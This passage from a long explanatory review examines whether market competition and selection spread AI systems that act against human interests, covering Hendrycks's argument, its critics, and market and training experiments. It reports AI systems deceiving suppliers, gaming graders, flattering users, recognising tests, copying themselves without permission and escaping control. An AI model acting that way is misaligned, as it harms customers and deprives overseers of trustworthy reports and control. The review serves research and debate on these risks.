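| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

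Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all earned less with rivals nearby, as expected in a competitive market. All three also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and disputed terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Competition may not be the cause, since a seller with no rivals would also gain by cheating its suppliers. The rounds used different models and only a few games, so they don't show whether newer models collude less.

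### Do simulated markets predict real ones?

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in Chinese, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of its demand formula from a paper. It suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A model that thinks the customers and suppliers are simulated might cheat more than it would in a real shop, or it might behave better because it expects someone to be watching.

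Real sellers also have thousands of products, limited stock and customers who leave reviews. A bidder who lies about its abilities can lose the next contract or end up in court. People may still approve the prices. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial software in which an agent prepares price changes and an operator approves them.

The cost of using language models could also make real markets more competitive than some of the experiments. Getting a new price from a model every round is expensive, so a shop that sells cheap goods might do so only occasionally, and give the model summaries of past prices instead of the full record. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, this setup led to low prices when both sellers used it. But a shop with large profit margins can afford to use the full record, and two such shops might both earn more by doing so.

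Some field evidence comes from older pricing software. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found automatic repricing programs widespread on Amazon Marketplace, so programs there often respond to other programs. Deshpande and Jacobson cite real cases of algorithmic collusion but acknowledge that critics see no evidence that it is systematic. It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which can consider how a rival will react without first losing money in thousands of price wars.

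Real businesses run by AI have had more basic problems. Futurism reported that a Claude agent running a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, five of the businesses on its page, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programs, had made 11 sales and lost $1,013 in total. New businesses often lose money at first, and these may be very new. But these agents also have to find their own customers, which a simulated market supplies by formula, and until they do, they have little opportunity to collude on prices.

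## Does competition favor AI systems that act against human interests?

Owners tend to keep and copy the AI systems that earn them the most, so the features of those systems become more common, whatever they are. Hendrycks argues that under competition this process will tend to spread AI systems that work against people, even if nobody wants such systems. His 2023 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

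1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems keep features of earlier ones, and some systems spread more than others. These conditions are enough for natural selection.
2. Competition weakens people's deliberate control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system spread at the expense of others.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

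Hardly anyone in the debate denies that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. Critics deny that people are losing control, and they also deny that selection makes AI systems selfish while people remain in control.

### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that a population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, later members tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate more than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Early browsers had different features, developers built new versions from old ones, and people switched to whichever worked better. Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft later built its own browser on the same technology as Chrome.

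AI systems meet all three conditions. A bank and an army may give the same model different goals and restrictions, which creates variation. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, so a new model resembles earlier ones even if they train it from scratch. Customers use some systems far more than others, so systems also differ in fitness, which is how much a variant persists and multiplies compared with its rivals.

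The conditions for evolution are so easy to meet that meeting them is, on its own, little evidence that AI systems will act against human interests. Hendrycks says that languages, car designs and musical genres also evolve, and these are unlikely to take power from people. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act in the world and could eventually manage without people.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they ask how closely it resembles evolution in nature. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several scales, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals that reproduce with small random mutations are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are a marginal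 one because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce.

They also think AI development is far from a clear case of natural selection. Animals inherit their features from their parents, so family lines stay separate, but AI companies borrow ideas from all their rivals. If a careful developer can copy a careless developer's best idea within a month, the idea gives the careless one no lasting lead. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, while mutation mostly makes small changes.

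But borrowing can also speed up evolution. Bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies this to software, as the biologist Rob Brooks explains in Stuff. A language model might work out which ability it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for that ability and add it to itself.

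Borrowing therefore makes it harder for one family of systems to displace the others, but it can help a particular trait spread. For example, if hiding fees from customers raises profits, every company's agent could soon hide them.

### Who decides which systems spread?

Hendrycks expects people to lose control partly because restrictions cost money. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has an advantage whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices, though it may rarely do so. A cautious developer can restrict its own agents but can't stop others from selling less restricted ones. A system also becomes difficult to remove once it is running something essential, such as a power grid.

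His historical evidence is a change in how people build AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, built two decades later, mastered several games by playing against itself, but nobody could read its strategy from its code. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the new methods worked better.

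Less transparent systems aren't always more dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have become better aligned over time, meaning they score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. On this view, the pressure to release models also gives companies a reason to develop better tools for aligning them.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people still choose which AI systems to copy. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are much more domesticated than house cats, which are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. People can also look ahead. A breeder can stop breeding from a dog that bites, and a developer can withdraw a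 model that deceives its users.

AI systems now do more of the work of designing their successors, so this control is less complete than it was. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a halfway case in which people decide which systems get computing power, but the systems determine what the new variants are like.

Hendrycks had answered the point about human choice in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He wrote that people who are formally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be the safest option. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection, in which people choose, from natural selection.

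Suppose a gym tests two AI agents that handle cancellations. One cancels memberships on request, while the other makes canceling sound so complicated that a fifth of the members who call give up. The gym keeps the second agent, and other gyms copy it. People make each of these choices knowing the results, and the trait that spreads is bad for customers.

Boudry would attribute this harm to people who want to make money, not to blind evolution. He compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The gym's members are harmed either way, but the cause affects what a government can do. A large enough fine would make the gym choose the other agent, but would have no effect on a program that copied itself without an owner.

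So people can control which systems spread and still select for harmful traits. Hendrycks is right that a human decision doesn't guarantee a safe choice, but he also has to show that competition will regularly make the harmful choice the profitable one.

### Why planes became safer

Boudry and Friederich point to technologies that became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete for passengers, who want to travel safely, so a bad safety record can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that competition between providers would wear down safety standards.

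Hendrycks also discusses aviation, but he credits regulation for its improved safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. Boudry and Friederich agree that regulation helped, along with better engineering and passengers' preferences. This history shows that a competitive industry can become safer, but it doesn't show that competition alone would have made aviation safer. The two Boeing crashes described earlier happened despite decades of regulation, when the company was under pressure from a competitor.

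Airline passengers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash could kill them. Someone who uses an AI agent to flood a website with fake reviews may lose nothing from the harm it does. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident harms neighbors who may not be customers, but it is also among the most heavily regulated industries.

Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that a nuclear regulator can check for a limited set of known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system could cause harm in far more ways than anyone could list. They add that engineers understand reactors much better than they understand modern AI models.

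They don't think either difference would make AI selfish. A system with many uses faces many kinds of tests and rules, and farmers bred useful plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But breeding without that knowledge was sometimes dangerous. Breeders made some potato varieties poisonous by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene.

### What does "selfish" mean here?

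Hendrycks calls an AI system "selfish" if its behavior helps it spread at the expense of others, even if it doesn't want anything. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke is selfish in the same sense. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant along with the grass and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without any ill will toward the ant.

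He imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to turn off and one so much a part of daily operations that turning it off would be a nuisance. Owners will probably keep the second one longer. Developers may then imitate it, so systems that are hard to turn off become more common without any of them trying to survive.

This definition covers very different behaviors. Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it takes over a clerk's job, and also if it pretends to be obedient until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Competition clearly spreads systems that replace clerks, but this is hardly evidence that it will spread systems that deceive their owners.

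Boudry and Friederich find a similar problem with "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets these conditions, but the selfish animals in his argument mostly come from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Breeders made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Dog breeding meets the same conditions but had the opposite result because breeders selected for different traits.

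Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight. An army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill, while keeping complete control over which ones it copies.

### Why evolution might not make AI kind

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors, and worker ants spend their lives helping a queen to reproduce. Hendrycks doubts that similar forces could make AI systems helpful to people.

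Evolution can favor helping relatives because they often carry the same genes. In the standard rule from biology, a gene for helping spreads if the number of offspring the relative gains, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the number the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a bird that gives up one chick of its own to help a sibling has to add more than two chicks to the sibling's brood. People share almost none of the information that AI systems pass on, so under this rule a benefit to people has almost no weight. Kinship would lead two copies of the same model to favor each other, because they share nearly all of that information.

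Reciprocity makes helping worthwhile when the other party can return the favor, or when a good reputation attracts help from others. This could work well while people and AI systems need each other. But Hendrycks thinks an AI far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't. This would protect people only if a group of AI systems did better with people in it than without. Members of a group can cooperate with each other and still be hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are, and people might be the outsiders.

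Greater intelligence might make AI systems more moral, but Hendrycks thinks it would be reckless to count on this. That would happen only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and the AI systems acted on them.

The argument about reciprocity depends on timing, because AI systems have a lot to gain from being useful to people as long as people own the data centers and pay the electricity bills. Much of dogs' gentleness also comes from deliberate breeding, which none of these mechanisms covers. Hendrycks discusses deliberate control separately, as a possible remedy that includes training, inspection and regulation. His doubts about kindness therefore matter most if people have already lost control over which systems spread.

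### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

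In Tierra, a small digital ecosystem built by researchers, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no person chooses the winners. According to Boudry, such systems have produced parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races, although the programs are very simple and can't leave their enclosure. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that the rabies virus also manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. Evolving AI systems could therefore become dangerous long before they match human abilities.

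Müller and colleagues also worry that AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Breeding cows for milk, by contrast, doesn't make them any better at escaping. Boudry answers that people have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

A chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that write code and use the internet. OpenAI's runaway agents, mentioned earlier, are better evidence that capable systems can escape human control. But a Darwinian explanation requires that they escaped because escaping had given earlier agents an advantage, and nobody has shown this.

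The two sides also disagree about current practice. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of companies and hobbyists can modify and copy it. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without any central plan, and he expects people's different aims to take AI in many directions. He may be right about most traits, but if nearly everyone modifying the models wants to make money, they could all favor the same profitable trait, such as keeping users online for as long as possible.

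They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, creates a modified version and tests it. Müller and colleagues see this as a step toward open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. He compares the system to a corn breeder, an analogy he credits to Claude.

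### What testing can miss

Boudry then agreed, in a short PNAS commentary titled "Domesticated, not feral", that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but argued that his opponents had exaggerated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even breeding can go badly wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

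Suppose a developer compares two versions of an agent. Version A completes 90% of its tasks and never does anything disastrous. Version B completes 92%, but does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly show that B is more capable, but has only about a 10% chance of revealing the danger. The developer will probably release B. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

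Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that for most of history, breeders also chose dogs by their looks and behavior, without knowing anything about the underlying genetics. That is true, but a dog with a rare defect harms only the people near it, while a company can run the same defective model for millions of customers at once.

Foresight helps only if the breeder also measures the right thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate and test possible improvements to themselves. If the test rewards the wrong goal, trying more variants leads the agents to the wrong behavior faster, even while their scores improve. A company could therefore fully control which systems it copies and still breed a dangerous one.

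Deception makes testing harder still, because a system may behave well only while somebody is watching. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Boudry adds that a moth with false eyes on its wings survives to reproduce because it fools birds, while a language model gains nothing by fooling anyone. He thinks models that deceive are mostly imitating deceptive people in their training texts, and notes that developers respond by retraining them.

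But a system can benefit from deception without a hidden motive. If a company keeps whichever sales agent sells the most, and misleading customers increases sales, then misleading agents will spread even if none of them has survival as a goal. The experiments described earlier, in which models trained to win customers usually became slightly more misleading, fit this account. But they covered only short periods of adaptation, so they don't provide the evidence Boudry asks for, which is that deceptive systems outcompete honest ones over many generations.

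### If some systems escaped

Müller and colleagues think breeding could give way to an open ecosystem, because AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests. Boudry thinks some systems will probably "go feral" eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. Feral animals have escaped human control and choose their own mates again.

Escaped AI systems could be hard to get rid of. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect attempt to delete escaped AI systems could likewise leave the ones best at hiding. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

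Boudry still doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. The comparison with parasites is more reassuring about human extinction than about lesser harms, since malaria has killed a great many people without wiping out humanity. Müller and colleagues also expect a successful replicator to compete with people for resources such as electricity. A parasite that depends on its host has less reason to exhaust the resources its host needs.

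### What could settle the dispute?

Both sides accept that Lewontin's conditions cover breeding as well as blind selection, and that blind selection among AI systems that reproduce freely would be dangerous. Boudry also supports the call by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how close that kind of selection is and how well breeding can prevent it.

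Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose in more varied ways than the usual idea of human control suggests. They find that none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling AI systems "domesticated" therefore won't settle whether competition favors those that act against human interests.

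Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest examining each AI system for five properties instead:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
- Something creates variation, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own code.
- Something makes some variants more successful than others, such as test scores, sales or evading detection.
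- It can reach the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

According to Boudry, the Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents don't reproduce in the wild. A customer-service agent that could rent its own servers would be a greater concern, even if it were less intelligent. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but don't say how much variation or inheritance would be too much. Their examples are rules without numbers, such as barring agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and keeping independent logs of their riskiest actions.

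Hendrycks's case would be stronger if a harmful trait kept spreading through several generations of commercial systems despite developers' efforts to remove it, and spread fastest where competition was fiercest. Boudry and Friederich's case would be stronger if developers in equally competitive markets reliably removed such traits without losing customers. If more capable systems kept needing more effort to control, that would support Müller and colleagues' worry about breeding for intelligence.

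A harmful trait can also spread by accident. If customers choose a model because it writes better code, and it also flatters them, flattery becomes more common even though it gave the model no advantage. To find out whether the trait helped, researchers would have to compare systems that were otherwise equally good. They would also need to know which systems descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of this lineage, covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models. With these records, researchers could tell whether a trait had passed from one system to the next or several developers had created it independently.

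## What do mathematical models and experiments show about selection among AI systems?

An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes how a trait can spread by accident, as flattery does when customers choose a model for its code and the model also happens to flatter them. Biologists use the equation for genes, but it applies to any trait that differs among variants, including the behavior of AI systems.

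### Three coding assistants

Suppose three coding assistants share a market, and customers care only about whether the code works. Each assistant's growth factor is its market share next year divided by its share this year.

| Assistant | Tasks solved | Share this year | Growth factor | Share next year | Answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 20% |
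| C | 95% | 20% | 1.5 | 30% | 40% |

This year, 19% of all answers flatter the user (0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%). Next year 22% will, although no assistant has changed and no customer wanted flattery.

To get the general rule, write q for a system's share, w for its growth factor, z for its level of the trait, and Δz for how much the trait changes when a new version replaces the old one. The new average is the sum of q × w × (z + Δz) over all systems, and the old average is the sum of q × z. Subtracting the old from the new gives:

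Change in average z = sum of q(w − 1)z + sum of qwΔz

The first sum is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The second is the average change between versions, counting each system by its new share. So the Price equation says:

Change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. In the example, selection contributes 0.5 × (−0.2) × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 3 percentage points. If C's developer released a new version that flattered in 30% of answers instead of 40%, transmission would contribute 0.2 × 1.5 × (−10) = −3 points, and the average would stay at 19%. If A and C flattered equally often, the selection term would be zero, even though C would still take customers from A.

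The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to work out why a trait spread. The result would be the same 3 points if customers loved flattery and ignored the code. The equation is also of little use for forecasting, because the covariance changes as the shares change. Once C has the whole market, no variation is left to select from, and flattery stays at 40% until somebody builds a new variant.

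Breeders have often changed traits they weren't selecting for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts how the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

### A market that charged by the word

In October 2026, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues published *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an experiment on whether AI agents change in the same way. Each market had 20 agents and ran for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

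Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote a variation of that survivor's prompt for the new agent.

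Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model what the market paid for. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan or learn, and only the mix of prompts could adapt.

The agents were under strong pressure from the start. The average agent got 37% of its answers right and wrote about 310 tokens. At those rates, it would lose about 215 units a round in the first market and 210 in the second, and go bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, it needed to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

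Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money. In each round, the program removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of random others. These are the averages of ten runs of each version:

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
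| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The neutral version matters because prompts can change without selection, as the second term of the Price equation allows. Accuracy and token use both rose in the neutral version, though not significantly, perhaps because Sonnet tends to make instructions more elaborate when it rewrites them. The experimenters therefore compared the final round of each market with the final round of the neutral version. By this test, selection explains three of the four changes. The exception is the rise in tokens in the market where errors cost money, since its final figure of 443 is not reliably higher than the neutral version's 383 (p = 0.212). Rewriting might also account for about half of the rise in accuracy in that market, because accuracy rose by 29 points without selection and by 57 with it.

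Rewriting is less likely to explain the collapse in accuracy, because it seemed to push accuracy up. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were usually right more often (a correlation of 0.82), and the link was almost as strong in the neutral version. Sonnet multiplies large numbers better when it writes out the steps, and charging for tokens removed the agents that did so. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market told agents to double-check their work. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

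These agents fit Hendrycks's definition of selfishness because their prompts spread by saving money at the customer's expense, though no agent was trying to do this. But the customer in this market paid 100 units for any answer. A real customer who could check the arithmetic would soon stop paying for answers that were wrong 90% of the time. The danger is greater for work that customers can't or don't check.

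Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a task in which they knew that writing less would hurt accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how selection can damage a trait that nobody priced, but it gives little evidence of how often this would surprise an attentive company. They used one model and one kind of problem, and they suggest testing a market that charges for both errors and tokens.

### Cooperation that depended on the model

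Selection doesn't have to make agents less useful or less cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Its agents repeatedly played a donor game, in which a player can give something up so that another player gains more. After each generation the top half survived, and new agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors.

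Cooperation and earnings rose over ten generations among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the same rule for survival, they didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o. This may be because some models were more likely than others to invent strategies that favor players who gave before. Giving benefits a player only if others use such strategies.

But the experiment had no version in which survivors were chosen at random, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the way new agents wrote their strategies might have caused the changes. If Claude tends to become more generous whenever it reads advice, cooperation could have risen even with random survival. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents also knew the rules and could reason about them, so it is difficult to separate the effects of deliberate strategy from those of selection. The three models are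 now several generations old, and newer ones might behave differently.

### Selection inside a single model

AI systems go through a kind of selection before any customer sees them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give high-scoring answers, so some kinds of behavior become more common in its answers and others less common, much as the three assistants gained or lost market share.

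Soubki and colleagues showed that the Price equation also holds here. An answer's growth factor is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For traits visible in the text, such as flattery, the transmission term is zero, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every hint, including the wrong ones in the final test. When hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, it ignored them. The changes they calculated with the Price equation matched the measured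 ones to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

They present hint-following as a hitchhiker, a trait that spreads although the reward doesn't target it. But hint-following spread because it was a shortcut to the reward, whereas the foxes' floppy ears didn't make a fox any tamer. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can double its score by following hints that are right half the time. In a second test, which is closer to the fox example, a larger model's patterns of internal activity that tended to accompany correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker.

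The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how reinforcement learning will affect a behavior from two numbers, how common the behavior is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives (its advantage). In the report's formula, each batch of training reinforces a behavior in proportion to its share of the answers multiplied by its average advantage. With the same advantage, a behavior in 10% of answers is reinforced ten times as much as one in 1%, and a behavior that never occurs is not reinforced at all. The two numbers together predicted the results of training better than the starting frequency alone.

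Researchers are especially interested in whether training favors reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users want something else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

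A mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. Suppose a model gets 10,000 training updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind of task benefits from 100 updates. A habit of asking what the grader wants could benefit from all 10,000, if what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. In the toy model, even a habit that is very rare at first can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

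The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions followed the grader's wishes more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. That was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. A model's starting tendencies matter too, because selection can't favor one of two habits that earn equal rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, stresses the importance of these tendencies in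 its account of selection in training.

Training and markets can both select among copies of an AI model based on what each copy did. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a training program may keep the copies whose actions earned rewards and drop the others, while a customer may give the next job to the copy that completed the last one.

But a developer has much more control over training than over a market. It sets the reward and can start subtracting points for a bad trait that begins to spread, a remedy that Soubki and colleagues propose but didn't test. Customers, by contrast, have to take a finished model as a package, so a buyer who wants C's code gets C's flattery as well. A developer can also save a copy of the model after each step and measure exactly when a trait began to spread, while outsiders rarely know how one commercial product descends from another. And a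 behavior that spreads in training gains only a larger share of one model's answers, not money or computing power that could keep it going after the developer decides to remove it.

Market pressure can still affect training. If customers switch to cheaper assistants, developers have a reason to reward shorter answers. Every new model might then be worse at problems that need long reasoning, before customers can choose between them.

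### When AI systems design their successors

In all these cases, people or simple rules determine how new variants arise. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London models the halfway case mentioned earlier, in which AI systems design their own successors but people allocate the computing power.

In biology, a later mutation can undo an earlier one, but an AI could design a successor almost entirely unlike itself. Harris therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program leads to possible successors and no branch returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness in the model is the amount of computing power that people give to its successors.

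A program's own fitness doesn't determine how well its descendants do in the long run. Suppose programs A and B start with equal computing power. People give A's first successors four times as much, but each later generation gets only 10% more than the one before. B's first successors get no increase, but each later generation gets 50% more. A's family is ahead for five generations. In the sixth, B's family has 7.6 times its original computing power and A's has 6.4 times. After 20 generations, B's family has about 99% of the total.

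Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which here is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. It is a geometric mean, so a family whose computing power alternately doubles and halves has an exponent of 1. A family with a lower exponent eventually has almost no computing power relative to one with a higher exponent. Evolution in this model favors programs that design good successors, even if they look unimpressive themselves.

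Harris proved that fitness need not rise over time. If every program designs a successor slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero.

Letting programs copy themselves gives only a weak guarantee about their average fitness. If every program has at least a 10% chance of producing a successor as good as itself, such as a plain copy, then average fitness, measured as a long-run geometric mean, is guaranteed only to stay above a tenth of the highest level any program can reach. This is because a plain copy keeps designing new programs, and most of those may be worse.

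Fitness does approach the highest reachable level under two stronger conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy, which can only make further copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each good design, and the best of them outgrow everything else. But locked copies also end up with nearly all the computing power, so a population that satisfies Harris's conditions almost stops improving itself, which companies racing to build better AI might not accept.

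High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Suppose human evaluators decide who gets computing power, and a program can earn up to 10 points of fitness by being useful and up to 3 by deceiving the evaluators. If some program can reach both maximums at once, and the two conditions for rising fitness hold, the population approaches 13 points, with maximum usefulness and maximum deception. Even if deception made programs less useful, one with 8 points for usefulness and 3 for deception would displace an honest one with 10.

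This result follows from an assumption that deception increases fitness, so it doesn't show that deception would benefit a program in practice. Evaluators who caught a program deceiving them might cut off its computing power. High average fitness also offers little protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because rare failures can continue even when nearly all programs do well.

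Harris suggests, as a provisional remedy, that people limit fitness and base it on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling human evaluators. He acknowledges that they might still find ways to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted. In the arithmetic market, for example, agents were charged according to an objective count of tokens, which they could not change by persuading anyone, but the agents that survived were nearly useless.

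Harris also lists important things the model leaves out. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. They also can't borrow from other families, as real developers can.

### The experiments still missing

Hendrycks's argument is about competition, but none of these studies tests whether fiercer competition makes harmful traits spread faster. Pilgrim and colleagues changed what cost money but kept the number of rivals the same. Their study also had no developer to read the prompts and discard bad ones, although Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks depends on such a person. In Harris's study, people can set the rules for fitness but can't repair a program.

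The arithmetic agents never chose moves against each other, and they couldn't spend what they earned. The agents in the pricing and bidding experiments chose moves against rivals, but the experimenters didn't replace the losers with copies of the winners. Vallinder and Hughes combined interaction with selection, but their experiment used a game about giving, which had no customers and no harm to outsiders. None of the studies follows competing commercial systems through several releases.

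A more direct test could start with the arithmetic market. Experimenters could let agents compete for customers who check only some of the answers, and add a developer who inspects the most successful prompts before anyone copies them. They could vary how many rivals each agent faces and how much the inspection costs, to see whether inspection stops bad answers from spreading or only makes the developer lose customers.

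## Could AI systems outcompete people?

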